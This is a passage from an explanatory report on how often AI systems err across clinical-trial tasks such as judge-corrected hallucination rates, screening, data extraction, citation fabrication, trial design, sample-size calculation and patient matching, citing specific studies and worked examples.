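
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

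Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of 10,000 sentences. Corrected for the judge's errors, the hallucination rate is 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%, which means about 260 sentences are wrong. The judge flags 208 of them, misses 52, and also flags 292 correct sentences. More than half of its 500 flags are false alarms, despite its 97% specificity.

This judge would be almost useless for showing that a system makes only one error per 1,000 sentences, because it would flag about 3% of a perfect system's output. If the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets to zero, even though the system may still have made errors.

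The correction also needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a calibration set labelled by people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that set. In the example above, if people had labelled 100 wrong and 100 correct sentences, a simple version of the paper's formula would give an interval from zero to about 7%. With 2,000 correct sentences instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 1.6–3.6%. When errors are rare, people should spend most of their labelling effort on correct sentences, because a small mistake in estimating specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate.

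If people have to label data anyway, they could skip the judge and estimate the error rate from a random sample. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that the judge helps most when about half the outputs are wrong. By their formula, human review alone is better than using the judge in the example when the true rate is 2.6%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human-only review on a benchmark of chatbot answers, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

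The accuracy of LLM judges varies widely. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six openly available models with experts on German hospital texts. The models caught between 13% and 90% of clinical errors in patient letters, depending on the model and prompt, and the most sensitive judge had the lowest overall agreement with the experts. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges missed 90.7% of hallucinations in replies from mental-health chatbots. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports better results for answers to patients' questions about surgery, with 93.1% agreement with physicians and a kappa of 0.852. Its judge used the same structured categories as the physicians, which probably helped.

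A bad judge can still have a high summary score. Wang and Li report an F1 score of 0.907 for theirs. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of flags that are right, and it does not count correct outputs that the judge passes. The judge passed only four of the 38 outputs that people considered free of hallucinations, so its specificity was about 11%, far too low for a useful correction.

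Omissions are a particular problem because the judge has to detect something that isn't there. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared an AI judge with a senior and a junior eye doctor. The AI judge agreed with the senior doctor more than the junior doctor did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 against 0.66), but less on completeness (0.44 against 0.57).

Researchers often calibrate judges on errors they planted themselves, which are easier to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of clinical notes scored 0.939 on false statements the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated. A correction based on the planted errors would overestimate the judge's sensitivity and so underestimate the true error rate.

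Even calibration on real outputs may not carry over to a new sample. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while the majority of clinicians rated only 6.7% unsafe. The judge's specificity works out to about 60% on those answers, but it was 55% on a fresh sample. Using 55% in the formula for the original 120 answers gives an unsafe rate just below zero, although the clinicians had found eight unsafe answers.

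### When the test itself is wrong

Errors in the reference standard count against the system. If a model is wrong on 1% of values and the reference standard is wrong on a different 2%, the measured error rate will be about 3%, and most of the apparent errors will actually be correct answers from the model. This problem gets worse as models improve. In the comparison by Long and colleagues described earlier, the human answers were inaccurate more often than GPT-4o's.

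Even experts can give unreliable reference answers. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the agreed reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. A study that had used only the weakest of the eight as its reference would have marked many correct answers wrong. It is safer to have several experts settle the answers together and to recheck the source whenever the model and the reference disagree.

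A test can also be too easy because the model was trained on the material. A model asked to extract results from a famous trial may reproduce them from its training data, and will then look more accurate than it would on a sponsor's confidential report. The CREOLA consultations have been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on them. Testers can avoid this problem by using documents written after the model's training ended, or detect it by changing a number in the source and checking whether the output changes too.

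Tuning on the test material causes a similar problem. Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts over successive rounds on the same consultations, then highlighted the best set-ups. One revised prompt reduced major hallucinations from four to one. Some of that improvement may be due to luck or to tailoring the prompt to those 25 consultations, and the only way to find out how much would remain is to test it on new ones.

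Finally, a measured hallucination rate applies only to the version, prompt and settings tested. Girish Nadkarni, one of the Mount Sinai researchers, argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that models need continued monitoring because developers keep retraining and updating them. GPT-5's worse result on the planted-error test shows that a newer model is not always safer on every measure.

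Updating the model being tested can also invalidate the judge's calibration, even if the judge stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judges assessed two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the denominator of the correction) was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that appears to rule out the correct ranking. A sponsor that changes models therefore needs human labels for the new model's output before it can trust the judge's figures.

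## How often does AI err when it reviews published trials?

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every trial that addresses a question and combine the results. When the trials are similar enough, the researchers pool the numbers in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger trials usually count for more. In the blood-pressure example, the sponsor might use such a review to decide how large an effect to expect, and so how many participants to recruit.

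Reviewers search for studies, screen them, extract data from those that qualify, and cite them in a report. AI can err at each step, but the typical error varies. A model extracting data errs mostly by leaving things out, while a model citing papers from memory often invents them.

### Finding and screening

Park, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CLINICALTRIALSHUB*, built a tool that searches two of the main sources for trials, the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. GPT-5.1 turns a question in ordinary language into a condition, a treatment and some keywords. Conventional software then queries the databases, ranks the results and merges entries that describe the same trial. The model can write a bad query, but it can't add a made-up trial to the list, because the list comes from the databases.

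Seven professionals, including a haematologist, a pharmacist and a statistician, tried the tool on questions typical of their work. Six found at least six relevant studies among the top 30 results, while five did so with PubMed and three with the registry. This is encouraging for a clinician who wants a few good papers, but it is little evidence of how well the tool would serve systematic reviews, which depend on how many relevant trials the search missed.

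For screening, sensitivity (the share of relevant trials that the screener keeps) matters more than specificity (the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects). Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 50 describe relevant trials, and an AI screener has 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It keeps 48 of the relevant trials and 495 irrelevant papers. Reviewers spend some time reading the 495 in full and discarding them. Missing the other two relevant trials is worse, because nobody will look at them again.

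Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The screener in the example is about 90% accurate, while a program that rejected every abstract would be 99% accurate but useless.

Missing a trial can also change the pooled estimate. If eight of ten equally large trials found that a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg and the other two found no effect, the pooled estimate is 6.4 mmHg. If the screener misses the two negative trials, the estimate rises to 8 mmHg, and the sponsor may recruit too few people for its own trial. Misses may not be random, because an abstract that plays down a disappointing main result may be harder for a model to recognise as relevant.

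Reviewers have long accepted a lot of extra reading to avoid such losses. PubMed offers two ready-made filters for clinical trials, one designed to miss as few trials as possible and one to exclude irrelevant papers. By Park and colleagues' count, the first returns 962,774 open-access papers and the second 138,279.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because relevant trials are scarce. A screener that found all 50 relevant trials in a test could have a true sensitivity of only about 93% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). Checking a small random sample of the rejected abstracts helps little because it would probably miss the few relevant trials among them. A better test is to run the screener on the search results of many finished reviews, preferably ones published after the model's training ended, and count how many of the included trials it keeps.

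### Extracting the data

*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) is the most detailed benchmark of data extraction. It uses 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Research staff made the reference standard by extracting data from the original papers by hand, and medical experts checked the choice of variables. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 then extracted data from the same PDFs. All three models were current in early 2025, and the first two are small and cheap.

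The researchers sorted the data into three types. Statistical results include sample sizes, means, confidence intervals and adverse events. Quality assessment covers signs of bias, such as whether the trial concealed who would get which treatment. Study information covers authors, populations and eligibility criteria. For each type they measured precision, the share of extracted values that were correct, and recall, the share of the values in the reference standard that the model found. (Recall is another name for sensitivity.)

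They began with a generic prompt that asked for the relevant characteristics and outcomes, then tried three ways to improve it. The most successful was a prompt customised to each meta-analysis, which named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and spine.

| Data type | Model | Generic prompt: precision / recall | Customised prompt: precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
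| Statistical results | GPT-4o-mini | 86% / 21% | 81% / 38% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 45% | 95% / 76% |
| | Grok-3 | 94% / 39% | 92% / 70% |
| Quality assessment | GPT-4o-mini | 87% / 73% | 86% / 73% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 70% | 92% / 73% |
| | Grok-3 | 94% / 76% | 95% / 78% |
| Study information | GPT-4o-mini | 77% / 52% | 75% / 76% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% / 63% | 85% / 81% |
| | Grok-3 | 91% / 75% | 89% / 84% |

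Precision was mostly high, but recall was poor, especially for the numbers that a meta-analysis pools. Customised prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one point. Merging the three models' answers raised recall by 5.9 points, while asking a model to review and revise its own answers raised it by only 1.8 points.

Part of the gain from customised prompts probably reflects the design of the test. The reference standard contained only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, and the generic prompt did not specify those outcomes. A person extracting data would normally have a form listing them, so the results with customised prompts are the fairer estimate of what these models could do. Even with those prompts, the best model missed about a quarter of the statistical results.

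Across all the set-ups, 88% of the errors were omissions and 10% were incorrect values. The rest were vague answers or wrong units. Many of the incorrect values look like distortions, in which the model attaches a number to the wrong group. For example, one model reported the proportion of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the proportion in the treatment group (5%).

Gemini also scored the answers, without being told which model had produced each one. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 96% of 900 sampled fields. That agreement is high enough to establish that recall was low, but a judge that is wrong about 4% of the time can't reliably distinguish 95% precision from 97%.

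#### Three tiers of automation

Li and colleagues use these results to propose how much checking each type of data needs. They set recall and precision targets for each tier, shown below with the results of the model with the highest recall.

| Tier | Data | Target: recall / precision | Best recall, with its precision | Proposed human role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, "achievable now" | Study information | 80% / 90% | 84% / 89% (Grok-3) | Accept automatically unless the model reports low confidence |
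| 2, "challenging but automatable" | Quality assessment | 85% / 95% | 78% / 95% (Grok-3) | Interpret the evidence that the model finds |
| 3, "human judgment essential" | Statistical results | 90% / 95% | 76% / 95% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Verify every value |

No combination of model and prompt met both targets in any tier when results were averaged over the 58 papers, even in the tier labelled achievable now. Grok-3 came close in the first tier, and some combinations met the targets on individual meta-analyses. But the proposal is better read as a ranking of where to relax checking first than as evidence that anyone could already stop checking.

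The ranking is sensible, except that the first tier includes eligibility criteria and population characteristics, which reviewers use to decide whether two trials are similar enough to pool. A wrong author name is harmless, but recording a trial of severe hypertension as one of mild hypertension could put it in the wrong analysis.

### Newer models and flagged review

Park and colleagues tested stronger models from late 2025 on 100 papers whose trials also had registry entries. They used the registry as the reference standard and compared fields such as study design, treatment groups, planned outcomes and eligibility criteria. On the values, GPT-5.1 reached 96% recall and 84% precision, Gemini 3 Pro 91% and 83%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 67% and 74%.

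The recall figures suggest that omissions are less of a problem than they were for the early-2025 models, at least for study information. The test left out trial results because registry entries for them are often missing or outdated, so it doesn't show whether models have improved on the weakest part of the earlier benchmark. The precision figures are also hard to interpret, because a model that copies the paper faithfully is marked wrong when the registry entry differs. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, which may have biased the scores slightly in its favour.

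*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did include results. The system fills in 133 columns, including efficacy and adverse events, for each trial of treatments for a form of advanced prostate cancer. One agent reads the whole paper, including page images. A second reads only the pages it finds by searching the text. A third extracts the values independently, then sees the other two sets of answers and chooses the final values. A separate verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. All of them run on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model small enough for a hospital or sponsor to run on a single graphics processor.

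The system was 91.70% accurate without human help, as scored by Claude Opus 5 against clinicians' annotations, with half marks for partly correct answers. A single pass by the same model scored 89.01%. The second agent on its own scored 92.27%, so the extra agents did not make the table more accurate, but they do help identify which cells to check. The system flags a cell when its first two agents disagree or the verifier can't reproduce the value. If a reviewer corrected every error in the flagged cells, which make up 15.6% of the table, accuracy would rise to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% if the same number of cells were chosen at random.

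Ahuja and colleagues report that checking the cells both agents left blank, as well as the flagged ones, would raise accuracy to 98.04%. Subtracting gives the following breakdown of where the remaining errors are.

| Cells | Share of the table | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Loss within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 15.6% | 3.5 | 23% |
| Left blank by both agents | 47.8% | 2.8 | 6% |
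| Both agents agree and the verifier reproduces the value | 36.6% | 2.0 | 5% |

The last row matters most for anyone hoping to skip review. Even where every internal check passed, the system lost about 5% of the available marks. Some of that loss may come from errors in the test, since the judge can err and 0.8% of the clinicians' reference values contradicted the page they cited. But the checks can also miss real errors, because agents built on one model can share a misreading, and a number can be on the cited page and still answer the wrong question. Most blank cells are blank because the paper doesn't report the value, so a reviewer would have to search all of them, nearly half the table, to recover the values the system missed.

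The researchers also tried having the verifier remove any value it could not reproduce. But 53% of the removed values were correct, so the researchers changed the rule to flag such values for review instead.

An accuracy of 92% may still compare well with manual work. Ahuja and colleagues cite an audit in which data extraction could not be reproduced for 17% of trials. But their own results come from one disease and one table design, and no human reviewer checked the flagged cells.

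### Citing papers from memory

Citation errors are easier to count, because a paper either exists or doesn't. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. They ran the test on 10 March 2026 with web search turned off, and told the models to answer from training data only and not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced which reference, then looked up all 300.

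| Model | Any inaccuracy | Major error or fabrication | Fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The 55.0% includes small mistakes that a reader could usually work around, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number. The 28.3%, or 85 references, cited papers that don't exist.

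The fabrications clustered by topic. Grok-4 made no errors in its ten references on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but all ten of its references on brain monitoring had errors, and nine were fabrications. Once the researchers allowed for this clustering, the difference between Grok-4's 50% and GPT-5.3's 27% was no longer statistically significant. They asked each model about each topic only once, so repeating the test could give rather different results.

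Topics with large, famous trials had fewer fabrications. The rate was 6.7% for blood-pressure control after a brain haemorrhage and 50.0% for brain monitoring, which has no large randomised trials. Seifi and Seyfi treat this pattern as exploratory. If it holds, sponsors are likely to see more fabrications, because they often work on drugs and diseases with little published research.

Most of these fabrications would be easy to catch. Journals give papers a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that leads to the paper online, and PubMed assigns its own number. Of the 85 fabricated references, 36 had a wrong or broken identifier and 46 had none. A program that looked up every identifier, and searched for the title when there wasn't one, would find nearly all of them. Checking only that an identifier works is not enough, because the other three references had working identifiers.

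Even so, fabricated references get published. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) reports on a *Lancet* study, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026. These are shares of all papers, whether or not the authors used AI, so they can't be compared with the 28.3%. The increase suggests that a growing number of authors, peer reviewers and editors are not looking up the references.

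#### What changes with live search

A model with live search can copy a reference from a database instead of reconstructing it from memory, which removes the main cause of invented references. Seifi and Seyfi contrast their results with a study of OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, which searches the web. The system's results matched published meta-analyses 83% of the time, and it produced no hallucinations. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much live search would have reduced the 28.3%.

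With search, the more likely failure is citing a real paper that doesn't support the sentence. Park and colleagues measured something close to this with FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that gives a model a document and tells it to answer only from that document. An answer passes if the document supports every factual sentence in it. On 100 medical questions, three AI judges passed an average of 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, 77% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and 68% of GPT-5.1's. So 10% to 32% of answers failed even though the model had been given the right document. GPT-5.1 had the lowest pass rate, although it was the best of the three at filling in registry fields.

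As judges, Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 86% of its own answers and GPT-5.1 passed 69% of the same answers. Looking up the DOI would not expose these errors. Someone has to read the cited passage, so EviSearch shows reviewers the page and highlights the value.

### When agents read 55,984 trials

When a review covers enough trials, nobody can read every passage. Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (*The Virtual Biotech*, 2026) used more than 37,000 AI agents to record the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials and link them to data on the genes the drugs target. Drugs aimed at genes active in only certain types of cell were 40% more likely to move from the first phase of testing to the second, were 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

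The paper's abstract gives no error rate for the 55,984 trial records. Checking them all by hand, at ten minutes per trial, would take about 9,300 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work. The system includes an AI "scientific reviewer" that evaluates methods and claims and can send work back for further analysis, but this doesn't replace a measured error rate, because the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agents it reviews. The project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, describes the results as hypotheses that need further testing.

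How much such errors matter depends on which result they affect. Suppose that 40% of drugs really move to the second phase, whatever kind of gene they target, and that the agents wrongly record 5% of the failures as successes, but only for drugs aimed at cell-specific genes. Those drugs would then appear to succeed 43% of the time, a relative increase of 7.5%. An error of that size couldn't explain a 40% difference. Now suppose that only 10% of drugs reach the market. The same 5% error would raise the apparent rate to 14.5%, a relative increase of 45%, which is nearly the whole of the reported effect. (These success and error rates are invented, and there is no evidence that the agents erred in this lopsided way.)

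By re-reading a random 500 of the trials, less than 1% of the total, people could estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. They would need a larger sample, divided by type of drug, to find out whether the errors favoured one group. Checking a sample would be a reasonable replacement for full review when looking for a statistical pattern across thousands of trials, but not for a meta-analysis of ten trials, where one wrong number can change the result.

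### What evidence-synthesis bodies ask for

Cochrane, an international organisation known for its strict standards for systematic reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently and considers this highly desirable for all other data. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another verify them. Both practices predate language models and exist to catch human mistakes.

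Cochrane has also issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, the statement holds researchers responsible for the final output and calls for transparent reporting of any AI use. More detailed guidance, Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), exists in draft. The protocol adds that researchers in the field still consider human oversight essential. However, holding researchers responsible is a weaker requirement than a second reader, and it doesn't establish how low the error rate has to be before they can stop checking.

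The protocol, posted in June 2026, describes a study that could help set such a level. In one team, a person will extract data from 100 trials in children and a second person will verify the data. In the other team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 will replace the first person. An adjudicator who doesn't know which team produced which answer will settle the disagreements and grade each error as inconsequential, minor or major.

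The design will undercount errors in two ways. The adjudicator will not check answers on which the teams agree, so the study will miss errors that both make, as Long and colleagues' comparison did. If a team picks the wrong primary outcome, the study will count one error, even though the result extracted for that outcome will also be wrong.

Both teams also include a human verifier, so the main comparison doesn't measure how the model would do without review. A smaller, exploratory part of the study comes closer to measuring that. The researchers will give Claude its own extractions, some with known errors, and ask it to check them against the papers. If it misses an error, they will tell it which item to correct and see whether it can, though it wouldn't get that hint in autonomous use.

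## How often does AI err when it designs trials and analyses their data?

A draft protocol describes a trial that doesn't exist yet, so reviewers can't check it against a source the way they can check a result extracted from a paper. Its mistakes are mostly poor choices, such as excluding the wrong patients. The evaluations of AI-designed trials score those choices and do not report a separate hallucination rate.

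### Eligibility criteria and endpoints

*From RAGs to riches* (Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on writing the eligibility and endpoints sections of protocols for 14 diseases, 140 sections in total. The team, from Boston Consulting Group, scored the sections using expert judgement and a checklist that GPT-4 applied. The medical terminology was right more than 99% of the time. The score for clinical thinking and logic, which measures how closely a section follows regulatory guidance, was just over 40%.

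For a late-stage tuberculosis trial, for example, GPT-4 proposed excluding people with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. Under the guidance, sponsors should include people with HIV, because so many tuberculosis patients have it, and the other groups where feasible. GPT-4's draft contains no false statements, but a trial run that way could not show whether the drug works in many of the people who need it.

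The researchers then let GPT-4 search guidance documents, the trial registry and the scientific literature before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The logic score rose from about 33% to 86% for eligibility criteria and from about 50% to 73% for endpoints. GPT-4 also began to cite references, and nearly 80% of these were correct and appropriate. That figure does not separate invented papers from real but irrelevant ones, so the fabrication rate cannot be calculated from it.

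In *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the title, summary and basic facts of 20 trials published or registered after its training data ended, and asked it to fill in the rest. Two clinicians found that its designs agreed with the originals on 93% of treatment groups and 88% of recruitment details (age and sex), but on only 55% of eligibility criteria and 53% of outcome measures. The 93% is inflated because the model's input already named the treatment. The 55% is the share of the model's own criteria that matched, so it does not account for criteria the model left out.

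A criterion that differs from the original isn't necessarily wrong. The clinicians rated the AI designs about as highly as the originals for safety and clinical accuracy. Two competent teams would also write somewhat different criteria for the same trial, so the 55% is a better measure of resemblance than of error.

### Choosing a statistical design

Researchers have given newer models a harder test, which involves designing early cancer trials. These trials look for a suitable dose and follow rules for when to raise it. In the traditional "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose, and three more receive the same dose if one of the first three has a severe side effect. Sponsors used to look for the highest dose that patients could tolerate, but the FDA now wants them to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm. Language models have learned from past trials, most of which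 are therefore a poor guide to what a sponsor should do today.

In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a decision tree from how experts currently choose a trial design and applied it to 617 trials. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, to recommend a design for each trial, and accepted any design of the same class as the reference design. The table shows averages over the five models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class of design, so a model can't score well just by always recommending the most common class.

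| Information given to the models | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic registry entry | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Registry entry and protocol details | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| The same, plus facts that experts had inferred | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Registry entry, protocol details and the decision tree | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Everything | 86.8% | 72.8% |

When the models worked through the tree, they made more errors on one inferred fact than on all the other questions combined. That fact was whether side effects appear late compared with the speed at which patients join. If they do, new patients may receive a dose before anyone knows whether it harmed the previous ones. The models also recognised only 20% to 45% of the trials that test doses of two drugs together. This distinction seems to be hard for everyone, since the experts rechecked the 51 trials first labelled as combination trials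 and moved 31 of them to the single-drug group.

With everything supplied, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% and the newer Claude Opus 5 reached 76.4%. These conditions were generous because the models had the same decision tree that produced the reference answers. The tree is still useful in practice because the model answers each question separately and gives a reason, so a statistician can find a wrong answer without reconstructing how the model reached its recommendation.

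### Sample size

Calculating a sample size involves arithmetic and assumptions, and researchers have mostly tested the arithmetic. In early 2025, Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, gave GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 the same 24 textbook problems twice. GPT-4o's answers were off by about 3% on average, and 37 of its 48 answers were within 5%. GPT-4 was slightly worse and less consistent. For one problem where the correct answer was 19 people, it answered 17 the first time and 24 the second.

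Both models underestimated the sample size more often than they overestimated it. Many of the shortfalls were only one or two people per group, which is typical of a common approximate formula. The researchers kept only the final numbers, so they could not check the models' working. The problem may be worse for trials that measure the time until an event such as death. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that models consistently underestimate the sample size for these trials.

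A wrong assumption can do much more damage than a 3% slip. For a trial that compares the average blood pressure of two equal groups, the standard approximate formula is:

n per group = 2σ²(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation (how much individual results vary) and δ is the true difference the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (90% power).

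In the earlier example of a literature review, a screener missed two negative trials, which raised the pooled estimate of the drug's effect from 6.4 mmHg to 8 mmHg. If σ is 15 mmHg, a trial needs 116 people per group under the correct estimate and 74 under the inflated one. The required sample size is inversely proportional to δ², so overstating the effect by a quarter reduces the number of participants by more than a third.

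The error then affects the rest of the trial. The sponsor budgets for 148 participants when it needs 232, and opens too few sites. The ethics committee reviews a protocol that states 90% power when the true figure is about 74%, so the chance of missing a drug that works rises from 10% to 26%. The trial is also less likely to detect side effects. If the drug causes a particular reaction in one person in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in the drug group falls from 69% to 52%.

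By comparison, a sample that is 3% too small because of an arithmetic error still has about 89% power. Arithmetic is also easier to check than the choice of δ. Anyone who repeats the calculation with δ = 8 will get 74 again, and will find the mistake only by checking the source of the 8.

In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested PowerGPT, in which a language model asks the user about the study and has a statistical program do the calculation. They randomly assigned 36 researchers, of whom 35 took part, to solve eight problems with either PowerGPT or textbooks, ordinary software and web searches. Of the sample sizes they completed, PowerGPT users got 94.1% right and the other group got 55.4% right. If unfinished problems count as failures, the figures are about 93% and 43%.

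The published percentages imply that PowerGPT users got eight of their 135 completed sample sizes wrong. About six of the eight seem to have come from choosing the wrong statistical test, so the errors made with the tool were mostly ones of judgement. Most participants in both groups described themselves as beginners or as unfamiliar with power analysis, and a sponsor's statisticians would probably have done better than the group that worked without the tool. Each problem also had a single agreed answer, so the experiment could not show whether PowerGPT helps people choose a realistic value for the assumed treatment effect (δ), where the serious mistakes occur.

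### Matching patients to trials

A model can compare the eligibility criteria in a trial's protocol with patients' records, usually by judging each criterion separately and then combining the judgements. TrialGPT, an influential early system from 2023, instead searched for trials that suited a given patient. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, TrialGPT found over 90% of the relevant trials while narrowing the search to less than 6% of the collection.

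For single criteria, *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* pooled earlier studies and found an accuracy of 93%, a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 84%. As in abstract screening, the many correct negatives raise the accuracy. These figures cover various machine-learning tools, so they are a poor guide to current language models.

Small error rates add up over many criteria. If a model judges each criterion correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, an eligible patient has only a 60% chance of passing all 25 criteria of a trial. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) warns that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who might be eligible in practice. In one of the studies it covers, giving more weight to the important criteria worked better.

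*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 341 patient-trial pairings at a French cancer centre. Two oncologists had judged each pairing independently, and a third settled disagreements. Mistral-7B, a small open model, recognised 92.2% of the eligible pairings, compared with 83.9% for GPT-4.5 and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that called every pairing eligible would score 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show that Mistral-7B was the best of the three. All three models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria.

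The researchers made two choices that favoured inclusion. They removed criteria that could not be checked from the records, such as those about blood samples and life expectancy. They also told the oncologists and the models to assume that a patient met any remaining criterion the record did not cover. That is reasonable for a first screen, but "eligible" here means only that nothing in a short summary ruled the patient out.

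*Translating evidence into practice* describes a version of TrialGPT that a hospital system in San Antonio ran on its own computers, using full patient records. Measured against expert decisions on 149 cases, it had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 97.8%, and 75.0% of the patients it called eligible were eligible. These percentages fit only one set of counts, in which the system found nine of 11 eligible patients and wrongly called three others eligible. With only 11 eligible patients, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 48% to 98%. In a smaller comparison, manual screening found only 36.4% of the eligible patients.

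#### Wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions

The harm from each type of error depends on whether a person confirms the match. If a coordinator opens the chart of everyone the system proposes, a wrong inclusion wastes a few minutes. A wrong exclusion is worse, because nobody opens that chart and the patient never hears about the trial. If the system tends to miss people with short or unusual records, the participants will also be less like the patients who eventually take the drug.

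Without the coordinator, a wrong inclusion can become a serious error. A blood-pressure drug that raises potassium could endanger a participant whose kidney disease the model overlooked. The FDA's guidance discusses a similar risk, in which a model decides which participants can go without inpatient monitoring. Ineligible participants can also make the drug's benefit harder to detect if it doesn't work in them. At the San Antonio system's precision, one in four people enrolled would be ineligible. The French rule for missing information would also be dangerous, because it would admit people whose kidney function nobody had measured.

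A sponsor could therefore want the same model to be lenient when a person confirms each match and strict when nobody does. The published figures measure agreement with experts, not how often a wrong match would have hurt someone.

### Extracting data from patient records

The best recent evidence on patient records comes from registries, which are databases that hospitals fill in by answering a fixed list of questions about each patient. This task resembles filling in a trial's data forms. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested AI on this task with 25 patients from an American heart registry. Two certified abstractors (people trained to answer such questions from records) answered every question before seeing any AI output, then resolved their disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions,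 and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones.

The two people agreed on about 98% of the questions before discussion. The models' answers matched the final human answer exactly in 87% of 4,214 cases and partly in 2%. The models were wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%. Agreement between two people is a slightly different measure from a match with their joint answer, but that can't explain a gap this large. Carta Healthcare, which ran the study, employs two of the four researchers, and the other two advise the company.

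Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions by how much clinical reasoning they required. Accuracy fell steadily as the required reasoning increased. The table covers the 157 questions that applied to at least 20 patients.

| Type of question | Example | Number of questions | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medication or event | Did the patient receive a given drug at discharge? | 62 | 96.1% |
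| Presence of a condition | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Haemoglobin | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the visit to the heart laboratory | 22 | 76.6% |
| Timing of an event | Time of arrival | 4 | 62.0% |

The average was 91.5% for these 157 questions but 84.0% for all 232, so the 75 questions that applied to fewer patients must have averaged only about 68%. Trials also have questions that apply to few patients, such as the details of an unusual adverse event, and an overall accuracy figure would largely hide errors in those.

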